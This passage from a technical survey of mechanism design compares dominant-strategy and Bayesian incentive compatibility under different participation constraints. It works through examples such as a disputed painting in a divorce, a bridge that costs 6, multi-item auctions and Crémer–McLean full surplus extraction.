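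This threat is stronger than necessary. When both report high, the arbitrator can instead use a lottery that burns the painting with probability 5/11 (about 0.45) and gives it to the husband with probability 6/11. When both report low, the husband gets it with probability 0.57 and the wife with probability 0.43. Low types then gain nothing by lying, and welfare is about 35.10.

The rise from 21.6 to 35.10 combines two changes, from DSIC to BIC and from fixed outcomes to lotteries. We can separate their effects by calculating the best DSIC mechanism with lotteries by hand. Under DSIC, a high report must carry some risk of fire whatever the other party reports. The best mechanism burns the painting with probability 1/12 if one party reports high and 1/6 if both do. If the painting isn't burned, it goes to the party with the higher report, or to either party with equal probability if the reports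 match. When the wife reports low, a low-type husband expects 1 from reporting truthfully and $2 \times \tfrac{11}{12} - \tfrac{10}{12} = 1$ from lying. When she reports high, he expects $-\tfrac56$ either way. Welfare is 33.28, so most of the shortfall at 21.6 came from the ban on lotteries.

### Letting the parties refuse

Conitzer imposes no participation constraint in these versions. Suppose instead that each party can stay out and get zero, the same as when the other party gets the painting. Adding interim IR changes nothing, because no type expects a loss in any of the four mechanisms above.

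The randomized BIC mechanism violates ex post IR. When both report high, the wife never gets the painting but suffers if it is burned, which happens with probability 5/11, so her expected utility is about −4.5. The arbitrator can fix this by treating the parties alike. When both report low, each gets the painting with probability 1/2. When both report high, each gets it with probability 3/11, which gives each high type an expected utility of $(300 - 50)/11$, or about 22.7. Low types still gain nothing by lying, and welfare is still 35.10.

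IR in every realization lowers welfare much more, because it forbids burning. Without burning, a report can only change a party's chance of getting the painting, with joint ownership counting as half a chance. Both types want that chance to be as high as possible, so both would choose whichever report gave the higher average chance. BIC therefore requires the average chance to be the same for both reports. The painting is worth $0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 2 = 21.6$ on average to either party, and the parties' chances add up to 1, so welfare is 21.6 under every mechanism that satisfies both constraints.

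Under DSIC, even the averaged condition lowers welfare. In the DSIC mechanism with lotteries, a low type facing a high type expects $-\tfrac56$. To raise this to zero, the arbitrator has to give the low type some chance of getting the painting, even though the other party values it more. A lone high type then gets it with probability 8/11 instead of 11/12, and welfare falls to 27.97.

| Mechanism | No IR, or interim IR | Ex post IR | IR in every realization |
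|---|---|---|---|
| BIC with lotteries | 35.10 | 35.10 | 21.6 |
| DSIC with lotteries | 33.28 | 27.97 | 21.6 |
| BIC, deterministic | 32.48 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| DSIC, deterministic | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |

In this single divorce example, adding ex post IR does not lower the optimal objective value under BIC with lotteries, but lowers it by 5.31 under DSIC with lotteries and by 10.88 under BIC without them. A deterministic mechanism cannot offset burning the painting with better outcomes in a lottery, so ex post IR alone rules out burning it.

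### The same divorce with payments

Payments can separate the types with far less loss of welfare than burning the painting. Conitzer next lets a benevolent arbitrator charge the parties, but counts their payments as lost welfare. The best deterministic DSIC mechanism ignores the husband's report. If the wife reports high, she gets the painting and pays 2. Otherwise the husband gets it for free. A low-type wife gains nothing by reporting high, because she would pay 2 for a painting worth 2 to her.

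The painting always goes to a party who values it most, and the only loss is the expected payment of 0.4, which leaves welfare of 36.88. In Conitzer's lecture slides, which express the same utilities on a different scale, the best BIC mechanism with lotteries has the same welfare. Neither party ever loses by taking part. With payments, requiring both DSIC and IR in every realization does not reduce welfare compared with requiring BIC alone.

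An arbitrator who keeps the payments as fees will choose a different mechanism. Under DSIC and ex post IR, the optimal deterministic mechanism gives the painting to a high type, if there is one, for a fee of 100. If both are high, the wife gets it. If both are low, the arbitrator burns the painting and must pay each party 10 in compensation. Expected revenue is $0.36 \times 100 - 0.64 \times 20 = 23.2$.

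The arbitrator does better paying 20 to burn the painting when both report low than selling it to a low type for 2, because the sale would reduce revenue from high types. If the husband could get it for 2 when both report low, he would also report low when he was high and his wife was low. The arbitrator would then collect 2 from the husband whenever the wife was low and 100 from the wife whenever she was high, for an average of 21.6. In the terms of the previous section, a low type's virtual value is $2 - \tfrac{0.2}{0.8} \times 98 = -22.5$, slightly worse than the −20 from burning. This comparison assumes only BIC and interim IR, so the stricter constraints do not reduce the arbitrator's revenue.

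But the choice between burning and selling is close. If the probability of a high type were 0.18 instead of 0.2, a low type's virtual value would be about −19.5, and the arbitrator would do better to sell.

### A bridge that costs 6

Two agents are deciding whether to build a bridge that costs 6, and their own payments have to cover the cost. Agent 1 values the bridge at 10 with probability 0.6 and at 1 otherwise. Agent 2 values it at 11 with probability 0.4 and at 2 otherwise. The bridge is worth building unless both values are low. The first-best surplus is

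$$0.16 \times 6 + 0.36 \times 6 + 0.24 \times 15 = 6.72,$$

where the terms are for only agent 2 being high, only agent 1 being high, and both being high.

Conitzer's software maximized this surplus under ex post IR, first with DSIC and then with BIC, and counted any payments beyond the cost as a loss. The table lists agent 1's type and payment first.

| Types | Probability | DSIC: chance of building | DSIC: payments | BIC: chance of building | BIC: payments |
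|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 0.24 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Low, high | 0.16 | 2/3 | 0.67, 3.33 | 1 | 0, 6 |
| High, low | 0.36 | 1 | 4, 2 | 1 | 4, 2 |
| High, high | 0.24 | 1 | 4, 2 | 1 | 0.67, 5.33 |

To see where the 2/3 comes from, let $q$ be the chance of building when only agent 2 is high, and $r$ the chance when only agent 1 is high. By ex post IR, agent 1 pays at most $q$ when it reports low and agent 2 reports high. If both are in fact high, agent 1 could make that report and get at least $10q - q = 9q$. Agent 2 could likewise get at least $11r - 2r = 9r$ by reporting low. DSIC requires the mechanism to give them at least these amounts when both are high, but the surplus to be shared is only $21 - 6 = 15$. Therefore

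$$9q + 9r \le 15.$$

Building for certain in both mixed cases would require 18. The designer therefore has to build less often in one of them. Doing so when only agent 2 is high loses less expected surplus, because that case is less likely (0.16 against 0.36) and both cases have a surplus of 6. Setting $r = 1$ leaves $6 \ge 9q$, so $q$ is at most 2/3. Expected surplus falls by $\tfrac13 \times 0.16 \times 6 = 0.32$, to 6.40.

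BIC avoids this loss because it only requires truthful reporting to be optimal on average over the other agent's types. If a high agent 2 knew that agent 1 was also high, it would report low and pay 2 instead of 5.33. But it doesn't know agent 1's type, and if agent 1 is low, a low report means the bridge isn't built. Agent 2's expected payoff is $0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 5.67 = 5.4$ from reporting high and $0.6 \times 9 = 5.4$ from reporting low. The mechanism reaches the first-best, and no agent pays more than the bridge is worth to it at any profile. The loss of 0.32 therefore comes entirely from DSIC, and ex post IR adds no loss under BIC.

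General theorems rule out this kind of success across all possible values at once, but not for particular values. In this example, changing the bridge's cost to 11 is enough to prevent it. Building is still worthwhile in the same three cases, but the first-best surplus is only 2.92. If the agents build whenever it is worthwhile, a high agent 1 can expect $0.4 \times 9 = 3.6$ from reporting low, and a high agent 2 can expect $0.6 \times 9 = 5.4$. Their expected information rents total $0.6 \times 3.6 + 0.4 \times 5.4 = 4.32$, which exceeds the surplus, so even BIC with interim IR prevents efficient building.

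Conitzer also solved a case with two possible projects, a boat that costs 1 and a bridge that costs 2. Each agent can use the boat, the bridge, either or neither, with equal probabilities, and gets 2 if the agents build something it can use. DSIC and ex post IR again limit how often they can build. If both agents want only the boat, either could report no interest and use the boat without paying whenever the other's report was enough to get it built. If $q$ and $r$ are now the chances of building the boat when only one agent is interested, one for each agent, then $2q + 2r$ cannot exceed the surplus of 3. The optimal mechanism always builds the boat when only agent 2 is interested, but builds it half the time when only agent 1 is. Expected surplus is 1.4375, against a first-best of 1.5.

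### Two bidders and two items

For a single item, the software reproduced Myerson's auction. Two bidders had values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability, and the computed rule sold to the higher bidder unless both values were below 0.5. The software was run with BIC and interim IR constraints, but a second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5 and suitable tie-breaking earns the same revenue of 0.5 under DSIC and ex post IR.

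With two items, A and B, the constraints no longer give the same revenue. In Conitzer's example, each of two bidders values each item at 1 (low) or 2 (high), which gives four equally likely types, LL, HL, LH and HH. A bidder's value for both items is the sum, except that an HH bidder gets a bonus of 2, for a total of 6. Under BIC and interim IR, the optimal auction earns 3.9375, or 90% of the first-best surplus of 4.375.

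The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the standard mechanism for efficient allocation, does much worse. It extends the second-price auction to several items by choosing the allocation with the highest total value and charging each bidder the loss that its presence causes the others. Its revenue here is 2.625, not 2.6875 as Conitzer states. With two bidders, VCG revenue is the sum of their values for owning everything, which average 3.5 each, minus the first-best surplus of 4.375.

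The optimal auction earns more partly by withholding items. It sells nothing if both bidders are LL, and if only one is LL, it sells just the items that the other values highly. This lowers the total value of the allocation from 4.375 to 4. The bidders keep only 1/16, all of which goes to an HH bidder.

The revenue lost to the stricter constraints can be calculated by hand. The seller can award items only to bidders who value them highly, give both to an HH bidder if there is one, and charge full value. This mechanism is DSIC and ex post IR, and it earns 3.875. A flow like those in the previous section proves that no other DSIC and ex post IR mechanism earns more. The BIC auction earns 1/16 more, or about 1.6%, because it also sells the less wanted item when both bidders are HL or both are LH.

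Those extra sales are worth 2/16 in expectation, but they give an HH bidder a reason to imitate a lower type and buy an item cheaply. Imitating HL or LH is profitable only against a rival of that same type. Under BIC, the bidder must choose one lie without knowing the rival's type, so a rent of 1/16 is enough to prevent both lies. Under DSIC, the seller must make lying unprofitable against each rival type separately, which costs 2/16 and cancels the gain from the extra sales.

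Yao (2016), in *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction*, solved the same auction without the bonus. The best revenue is $25/8 = 3.125$ under DSIC with ex post IR and $51/16 = 3.1875$, exactly 2% more, under BIC with interim IR. The BIC optimum also satisfies ex post IR, so, as with the bridge, the loss comes entirely from requiring DSIC instead of BIC.

Yao's formulas cover any number of bidders and any two values $a < b$, so they also show how typical the 2% is. If $p$ is the probability of the low value $a$, DSIC and BIC give the same revenue exactly when

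$$b \ge \frac{1+p}{1-p}\,a,$$

which is also exactly when selling the items separately is optimal. With two bidders and $p = \tfrac12$, the gap is largest at $b = 2a$, the case in the example, and disappears once $b$ reaches $3a$.

### One bidder who is offered a lottery

Conitzer's larger auction had two items and three bidders with eight types each. The optimal mechanism used lotteries, but the best deterministic mechanism earned the same revenue, 5.434. This raised the question of whether a seller of several items ever needs a lottery, and a problem with a single bidder answered it.

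The bidder wants one of two items, A and B. With probability 0.3 it values only A, at 1, with probability 0.3 it values only B, at 1, and with probability 0.4 it is flexible and values either item at 0.75. Without lotteries, the seller does best by charging 0.75 for A and 1 for B. The flexible type and the type that wants A both buy A, and revenue is $0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.825$. Charging 0.75 for both items earns 0.75, and charging 1 for both earns 0.6.

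With a lottery, the seller can charge 1 for either item and offer a ticket for 0.75 that gives A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. The flexible type is indifferent between the items and buys the ticket. A bidder who wants only A does no better with the ticket than by paying 1 to get A for certain. Revenue is 0.9, which is the first-best. The stricter and weaker constraints coincide for a single bidder, so this difference comes from lotteries alone.

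One example is enough to refute the conjecture that deterministic mechanisms are always optimal for several items, but it does not show how much lotteries usually add or the most they could add. *Pricing Randomized Allocations* (Briest, Chawla and colleagues, 2009) studies the upper limit for a buyer who wants one item and can buy one ticket. With two items, tickets that always award one of them can earn at most three times as much as the best item prices. With five or more items there is no limit, so a different prior could make the gain arbitrarily larger than the 9% in the example (0.9 against 0.825).

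That result requires values that are correlated across items. *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (Giannakopoulos and Hahn, 2026) studies a buyer who can use every item and whose values for them are independent. It proves that the optimal revenue is at most 2.5 times the revenue from the better of two simple schemes, pricing each item separately or selling everything as one bundle. The previous bound was 5.2, and an example in the paper with a ratio of 2.19 shows that the bound cannot go below that. Since both schemes are deterministic, a seller facing such a buyer loses at most 60% of the optimal revenue by avoiding lotteries.

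### Computing times

The experiments also measured how long each version took to solve. Conitzer generated random problems, which by default had four agents, four outcomes, four types per agent and no payments, with welfare as the objective. The average times in seconds were as follows.

| Participation constraint | DSIC, deterministic | DSIC, lotteries | BIC, deterministic | BIC, lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
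| None | 8.32 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 0.06 |
| Ex post IR | 8.20 | 1.38 | 1.67 | 0.12 |
| Interim IR | 8.11 | 1.42 | 1.65 | 0.11 |

Solving took much longer under DSIC than under BIC, and the gap grew with the number of agents. With five agents, the deterministic problem took 710 seconds under DSIC and 10 under BIC. Allowing lotteries reduced these times to 48 and 0.5 seconds. Revenue was harder to maximize than welfare. With four agents, the software took 85 seconds to find an optimal deterministic mechanism under BIC and had not found one under DSIC after six hours.

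Conitzer concludes that the effect of IR on computing time is "entirely negligible", but the test was weak. The random utilities ranged from 0 to 99 and there were no payments, so no agent could do worse than its outside option of zero, and the participation constraints excluded no mechanisms. The times therefore measure the effect of adding redundant inequalities to the program. They provide little evidence about problems like the divorce, where the participation constraints change the optimal mechanism.

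## Theorems on when the stricter constraints cost nothing

In the small cases with payments, the stricter participation constraints never lowered the optimum under BIC, but replacing BIC with DSIC sometimes did. Several theorems explain this pattern, and most of their proofs are constructive. They start with a mechanism that satisfies a weaker constraint and change its payments, and sometimes its outcomes, until it satisfies a stricter one. A designer can therefore solve the easier program first and convert the solution.

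### From interim to ex post participation

Daskalakis and Weinberg (2018), in *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design*, give a conversion for auctions of several items. Start with an auction that satisfies BIC and interim IR. Let $\bar v_i(\theta_i)$ be the expected value of what bidder $i$ receives when it truthfully reports $\theta_i$, and let $\bar\pi_i(\theta_i)$ be its expected payment. Both are averages over the other bidders' types and the mechanism's lottery. The new auction allocates the items as before, but it charges the bidder a fixed fraction of its reported value for whatever it receives:

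$$c_i(\theta_i) = \frac{\bar\pi_i(\theta_i)}{\bar v_i(\theta_i)}.$$

Interim IR means the expected payment is at most the expected value, so this fraction is at most 1. A truthful bidder therefore never pays more than it values its items, and a bidder who receives nothing pays nothing. IR now holds in every realization, which implies ex post IR.

The expected payment after a report $r_i$ is $c_i(r_i)\,\bar v_i(r_i) = \bar\pi_i(r_i)$, the same as before. When types are independent, this holds whatever the bidder's actual type, because that type does not affect the distribution of the others' reports. Each report also gives the bidder the same items with the same probabilities. Every type therefore gets the same expected utility from each report as in the original auction, so truth-telling is still optimal and expected revenue is unchanged.

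The earlier second-price auction with a side bet of 30 on the second bidder's report is an example. A first bidder with value 100 wins the painting with probability 3/4, so its expected value is 75. It pays 20 against a low rival, and against a high one it wins half the time and pays 100, so its expected payment is $10 + 25 = 35$. The bet adds nothing on average. The fraction is therefore $35/75$, and the new auction charges this bidder 46.67 when it wins and nothing when it loses. Its expected payment is still $\tfrac34 \times 46.67 = 35$, but it can no longer lose money.

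The argument requires independent types. If types are correlated, an agent's type changes the payment it expects after a lie, so the new payments can make lying profitable. Agents must also be risk neutral, since the conversion preserves only average payments. Values must not be negative, because a party who suffers 10 when the arbitrator burns the painting would get back only a fraction of that loss. The designer can remove this last condition by charging each agent its full reported value for the outcome, minus the expected utility its type had in the original mechanism. A truthful agent then has the same utility in every realization, but the mechanism has to pay agents who receive nothing.

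Because both versions move money between type profiles, an arbitrator who cannot use payments cannot apply them, and they can violate a requirement that payments cover a cost at every profile.

The conversion also preserves BIC but not necessarily DSIC. Suppose each bidder has value 100 with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the seller adjusts the bet to keep it fair. A high-value first bidder then pays 73.33 when it wins. If it knew its rival had reported 20, it would gain 26.67 by telling the truth, but an expected 40 by also reporting 20, since it would then win half the time at a price of 20.

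A different correction works for DSIC auctions with independent types, provided that one type of each bidder values every item least. For each profile of the others' reports, the seller calculates the utility of that lowest type, charges the bidder this amount whatever it reports, and refunds the average of these amounts over the others' reports. A bidder's own report does not affect the correction, so truth-telling remains dominant. The lowest type then has the same utility at every profile, and interim IR ensures that this utility is not negative. Any other type values the items at least as much and could imitate the lowest type, so it does at least as well. In the example, this correction cancels the side bet.

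### When bidders have budgets

The conversion raises the price winners pay, which may exceed their budgets. In an example by Daskalakis and Weinberg, two bidders are commonly known to value an item at 10 each, but neither can pay more than 5. The seller can toss a coin for the item and charge both bidders 5, for a revenue of 10. Each bidder's expected value is also 5, so interim IR holds.

The conversion would charge the winner its full value of 10, which is twice its budget. If no bidder may take a loss in any realization, the seller can charge the winner only 5 and the loser nothing, so revenue falls by half.

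Daskalakis and Weinberg call the stricter condition ex post IR, but they require it to hold with probability 1, so it corresponds to IR in every realization. The example has only one type profile, so the averaged form of ex post IR is identical to interim IR, and charging both bidders 5 satisfies it. The loss comes entirely from ensuring that the bidder who loses the coin toss is not worse off for participating.

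### From the average over a lottery to every realization

The earlier repair for lotteries, which requires payment only if trade occurs, does not need independent types. For one buyer and one seller, Babaioff and colleagues show that it can also prevent deficits. If, at every type profile, a truthful mechanism satisfies IR and avoids a deficit on average over its lottery, the repaired mechanism satisfies both conditions in every realization.

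To see why, let $x$ be the probability of trade at a given profile, $v_s$ and $v_b$ the two values, $p_S$ the seller's expected receipts and $p_B$ the buyer's expected payment. The assumptions imply

$$v_s x \le p_S \le p_B \le v_b x.$$

If $x$ is positive, dividing by it shows that if the buyer pays $p_B/x$ and the seller receives $p_S/x$ only when they trade, neither is worse off and there is no deficit. If $x$ is zero, so are both payments. If the original payments balance exactly, so do the new ones. For example, suppose the seller's value is 20, the buyer's is 60, and they trade with probability 1/2. If the buyer's expected payment is 25 and the seller's expected receipts are 15, the new mechanism charges the buyer 50 and pays the seller 30 when they trade.

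This conversion treats each profile of reports separately and leaves expected utilities at each one unchanged. It therefore preserves DSIC, even when types are correlated. An auctioneer can do the same with several items by calculating the fraction $c_i$ at each profile instead of averaging over the other bidders' types.

### From BIC to DSIC

Turning a BIC mechanism into a DSIC one can require changing the allocation as well as the payments. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with an auction in which each of two bidders has a low or high value with equal probability. Each bidder's chance of winning is as follows.

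| | Bidder 2 reports low | Bidder 2 reports high |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 reports low | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Bidder 1 reports high | 1/4 | 1/2 |

BIC requires that a bidder's average chance of winning does not fall as its value rises. Here the average is 3/8 for both types, so suitable payments make the auction BIC. DSIC requires that the chance does not fall for any given report by the rival. When the rival reports low, a bidder's chance is 1/2 if it reports low and 1/4 if it reports high, so no payments can make the auction DSIC. But if the seller gives each bidder a chance of 3/8 at every profile of reports, each type wins as often as before and the auction can satisfy DSIC.

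Manelli and Vincent (2010), in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model*, proved that in the standard auction model, any BIC mechanism can be replaced by a DSIC mechanism that gives every type the same expected probability of trade and the same expected payment.

Gershkov and colleagues extend the result to other collective decisions, including public projects and bilateral trade. They assume that agents are risk neutral and have independent types. Each type must be a single number that affects only that agent's own utility, and the utility of each outcome must be linear in that number. Their theorem also holds for finite sets of types, so it applies to mechanisms computed by linear programming.

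Their method takes all the allocation rules that preserve each type's average allocation and each outcome's overall probability, and selects the one with the lowest expected sum of squares of the agents' allocations. Suppose this rule lowered some agent's allocation as its type rose, for one profile of the others' reports. BIC guarantees that the agent's average allocation does not fall, so its allocation would have to rise for some other profile. Slightly mixing the outcomes of the two types at both profiles would preserve the averages and reduce the sum of squares, which contradicts the choice of rule. The selected rule therefore never lowers an agent's allocation when its type rises, and suitable payments make it DSIC.

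Two mechanisms are *equivalent* in this sense if they give each type of each agent the same interim expected utility and have the same expected social surplus. Their expected revenue is then also the same, but their outcomes and payments at individual profiles can differ. Earlier definitions required the same outcome at every profile, which is possible only if the original allocation rises with each agent's type at every profile.

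The DSIC mechanism that Gershkov and colleagues construct also satisfies ex post IR exactly when the original mechanism satisfies interim IR, because the lowest type's utility at each profile is a non-negative multiple of that type's interim utility in the original. In a single-item auction with independent values, a seller can therefore move from BIC and interim IR to DSIC and ex post IR without losing revenue.

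### Why DSIC still cost something for the bridge

The bridge that costs 6 meets all of these assumptions, yet the optimal surplus fell from 6.72 under BIC to 6.40 under DSIC. It fell because the agents' payments had to cover the cost at every profile, and equivalence preserves payments only on average. Applying Gershkov and colleagues' formula to the BIC mechanism gives the following payments.

| Types (agent 1, agent 2) | Probability | Build? | Payments | Payments minus cost |
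|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 0.24 | No | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Low, high | 0.16 | Yes | 0, 11 | 5 |
| High, low | 0.36 | Yes | 4.44, 2 | 0.44 |
| High, high | 0.24 | Yes | 0, 2 | −4 |

This mechanism satisfies DSIC and ex post IR, always builds the bridge when it is worthwhile, and gives each type the same expected utility as the BIC mechanism. On average, the payments exactly cover the cost. But when both agents have high values, they pay only 2 towards a bridge that costs 6. If an outside lender covered this deficit and kept the excess in the other cases, requiring DSIC instead of BIC would cause no loss.

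### Where the equivalence stops

Gershkov and colleagues found that equivalence can fail when any of their main assumptions doesn't hold. For example, BIC mechanisms can achieve a higher social surplus when values are interdependent, and they can earn more revenue when types consist of several numbers.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, worked out exactly which preferences guarantee equivalence when types are independent. Let $u(t, x)$ be the utility of type $t$ from prize $x$. An equivalent DSIC mechanism exists for every BIC mechanism, whatever the number of agents, the alternatives and the prior, if and only if

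$$u(t,x) = M(t)f(x) + m(t) + g(x).$$

The term $m(t)$ does not affect which prize a type prefers, and $g(x)$ affects all types equally. Types can therefore differ in how they compare prizes only through a single number, $M(t)$. For the bridge, $M(t)$ is the agent's value, and $f(x)$ is 1 if the agents build it and 0 otherwise.

The condition always holds if there are only two types or two prizes. With at least three of each, it holds only for a measure-zero set of utility functions. When it fails, some BIC mechanism in some setting has no DSIC equivalent, but the two constraints may still give the same revenue in a particular auction.

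Whitmeyer's counterexample has two agents, each with three equally likely types, and three alternatives. Agent 1's utility is the entry for its type in the following table, and agent 2's is the negative of the entry for its own type.

| | Alternative 0 | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Type 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Compared with alternative 0, type 1 gains 1 from alternative 1 and 2 from alternative 2. Type 2 gains −1 and 1, which is a different ratio, so one number cannot capture the difference between types. A BIC mechanism achieves an expected surplus of 2/3, while a DSIC mechanism that gives every type the same expected utility as the BIC mechanism achieves at most 5/9.

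DSIC alone is compatible with the higher surplus, since a VCG mechanism, like the BIC mechanism, chooses the best alternative at every profile. But DSIC requires larger information rents. If every type can get zero by staying out, Whitmeyer's inequalities imply that a DSIC mechanism collects at most 4/9 in payments on average. The BIC mechanism collects 5/9, or 25% more.

### How much DSIC can cost in auctions of several items

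A bidder with separate values for two items has a type made up of two numbers, so the equivalence theorem does not apply. In the auction with values of 1 and 2 where Yao found a 2% gap, selling the items separately earns 3 and selling them only as a bundle earns 2.8125. The best DSIC auction earns 3.125, which is 0.125 more than separate sales, and the best BIC auction earns another 0.0625.

Yao's formulas imply that, with two bidders, BIC revenue exceeds DSIC revenue by at most about 2.04%. This maximum occurs when the low value has a probability of about 0.45 and the high value is about 1.8 times the low one. The maximum is about 1.9% with three bidders and 1.6% with four. A gap can also arise when values are continuously distributed. Yao proves that it approaches 2% if each value is uniformly distributed over the two intervals from $a$ to $a+1$ and from $2a$ to $2a+1$, as $a$ grows.

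These figures apply only to two items with identically distributed values. In *An n-to-1 Bidder Reduction for Multi-item Auctions and its Applications*, Yao (2014) proved that the best DSIC mechanism earns at least a constant fraction of the best BIC revenue for any number of items and bidders, provided that all values are independent and each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of its item values. Cai and colleagues later showed that this fraction is at least one eighth. Their bound allows a loss of up to seven eighths, compared with about 2% in the solved cases, and the true worst-case loss could lie anywhere between the two.

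For bidders who want at most one item each, Daskalakis and Weinberg cite earlier mechanisms that also guarantee a constant fraction of the optimal revenue. Some of these offer posted prices to bidders one after another, and they are DSIC because a bidder cannot change the prices it faces.

All these comparisons assume that the seller knows the prior. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (2026) defines a different kind of equivalence for a seller who knows only a set of possible distributions. A mechanism's guarantee is its lowest expected revenue under any distribution in the set, and the seller chooses the DSIC mechanism with the highest guarantee. The benchmark is the best BIC revenue under whichever distribution makes that revenue lowest. The DSIC guarantee cannot exceed this benchmark, because a DSIC mechanism with ex post IR also satisfies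 BIC and interim IR under every distribution. If the two are equal, no mechanism has a better guarantee, even if a BIC mechanism would earn more under some other distributions.

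## Theorems on revenue when bidders' values are correlated

The conversion from interim to ex post IR and the equivalence of BIC and DSIC both require independent types. When bidders' values are correlated, ex post IR can reduce revenue, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. An auction with two bidders and two possible values shows how this revenue is lost.

### Two bidders with values of 1/2 or 1

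A seller offers a painting to two bidders. Each values it at 1/2 (low) or 1 (high) with equal probability. In the independent case, each of the four profiles has probability 1/4. In the correlated case, both values are low with probability 1/3, both are high with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed profiles has probability 1/6. The highest possible revenue is as follows.

| Values | Ex ante IR | Interim IR | Ex post IR |
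|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7/8 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Correlated | 5/6 | 5/6 | 3/4 |

DSIC mechanisms achieve all six figures.

Under ex ante IR, the seller collects the first-best. With independent values, at least one bidder is high with probability 3/4, so the first-best is $\tfrac34 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac78$. A second-price auction earns 1 if both bidders are high and 1/2 otherwise, or 5/8 on average, which leaves each bidder an expected gain of 1/8. If bidders sign up before they learn their values, the seller can charge each of them that amount as a flat fee. In the correlated case, the first-best is $\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac56$, the auction earns 2/3, and the flat fee is 1/12.

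Interim IR rules out flat fees, because a low bidder gains nothing from the auction and would stay away if charged one. With independent values, a low bidder's virtual value is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{0.5}{0.5} \times \tfrac12 = 0$ and a high bidder's is 1. Revenue therefore cannot exceed 3/4, the probability that at least one bidder is high. A fixed price of 1 achieves this bound and also satisfies ex post IR.

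With correlated values, the seller can do better by making the fee depend on the other bidder's report. Lavi and Feldman, in *Optimal Auctions For Correlated Private Values*, a talk on a paper they published in 2021, work out the fees for this example. Each bidder pays 1/3 if the other reports 1 and receives 1/6 if the other reports 1/2. A low bidder faces a high rival with probability 1/3, so its expected fee is

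$$\tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 - \tfrac23 \times \tfrac16 = 0.$$

A high bidder faces a high rival with probability 2/3, so its expected fee is

$$\tfrac23 \times \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 \times \tfrac16 = \tfrac16.$$

This equals what a high bidder expects to gain in the second-price auction, where it earns 1/2 against a low rival. Both types are therefore just willing to take part, and the seller collects the whole 5/6. Correlation lowers the first-best from 7/8 to 5/6 but raises the seller's revenue under interim IR from 3/4 to 5/6.

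Ex post IR forbids these fees, since a low bidder with a high rival would lose 1/3. Let $a$ be a bidder's chance of winning when both report low. Ex post IR limits its payment there to $a/2$. A high bidder with a low rival could gain $a/2$ by reporting low, so the seller has to leave it that much. Two low values are twice as likely as a particular mixed profile, so the seller gains $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac a2$ from the sale and gives up $\tfrac16 \times \tfrac a2$ in rent, for a net gain of $a/12$. Selling to a low bidder whose rival is high loses money because the two probabilities are reversed. Revenue is therefore at most $\tfrac1{12} + \tfrac23 = \tfrac34$.

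A second-price auction that breaks ties with a coin toss earns 2/3, because it leaves a high bidder a profit of 1/2 against a low rival when 1/4 would be enough to make it report truthfully. The seller can earn more by always breaking ties in favour of bidder 1. If bidder 2 reports low, bidder 1 wins and pays 1/2. If bidder 2 reports high, the winner pays 1. Bidder 2 can be charged this much because it can never win with a low report. Bidder 2 is equally likely to be low or high, so revenue is 3/4.

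Replacing DSIC with BIC would not raise the bound of 3/4 in this example. The bound depends only on a high bidder's gain from a low report, averaged over its rival's types, and BIC requires the seller to leave the bidder the same average gain.

### Full extraction through bets

The fees generalize to any number of bidders and values. Suppose the seller runs a second-price auction and charges bidder $i$ a fee $c_i(\theta_{-i})$ that depends only on the others' reports. As with the earlier side bet, truth-telling remains dominant. Let $R_i(\theta_i)$ be the expected gain of type $\theta_i$ in the auction. The seller collects the entire first-best if the fees satisfy

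$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} \gamma(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i)\, c_i(\theta_{-i}) = R_i(\theta_i) \quad \text{for every } \theta_i.$$

This is a system of linear equations, with one equation for each of the bidder's types and one unknown for each profile of the others' types. Each row of its coefficient matrix contains one type's beliefs about the others. A solution exists for any auction gains if the rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the rest. Dobzinski and Shaulker call this the *full-rank condition*. Crémer and McLean proved in 1985 that whenever it holds for every bidder, some DSIC auction with interim IR earns the whole first-best as revenue.

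In the correlated example, the rows are (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), which are linearly independent. With independent values, both rows are (1/2, 1/2), so every type expects the same fee, and no fee can take 1/6 from one type and nothing from another. Correlation does not guarantee full row rank. If a bidder has three possible values and its only rival has two, there are three equations but only two unknowns.

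Each fee works as a bet on the other bidders' reports. A high bidder considers the bet unfavourable but accepts it to enter the auction, while a low bidder considers it fair. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) characterizes the environments where such bets extract the full surplus, under both DSIC and BIC. Under BIC, the seller can also offer different bets to different types, and it is enough to meet the weaker condition that no type's beliefs are an average of other types' beliefs.

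The theorem requires correlation but not much of it. Suppose each bidder's value matches its rival's with probability $p$, where $p$ is above 1/2. The equations then give a fee of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{2(2p-1)}$$

against a high rival and a payout of $\frac{(1-p)^2}{2(2p-1)}$ against a low one. At $p = 0.51$, the values are almost independent, yet the seller can still collect the first-best of 0.8725. To do so, it charges a bidder about 6.25 when the rival reports high and pays out about 6.00 when the rival reports low, for a painting worth at most 1. At exactly $p = 0.5$ there is no solution, and the best revenue drops to 0.75.

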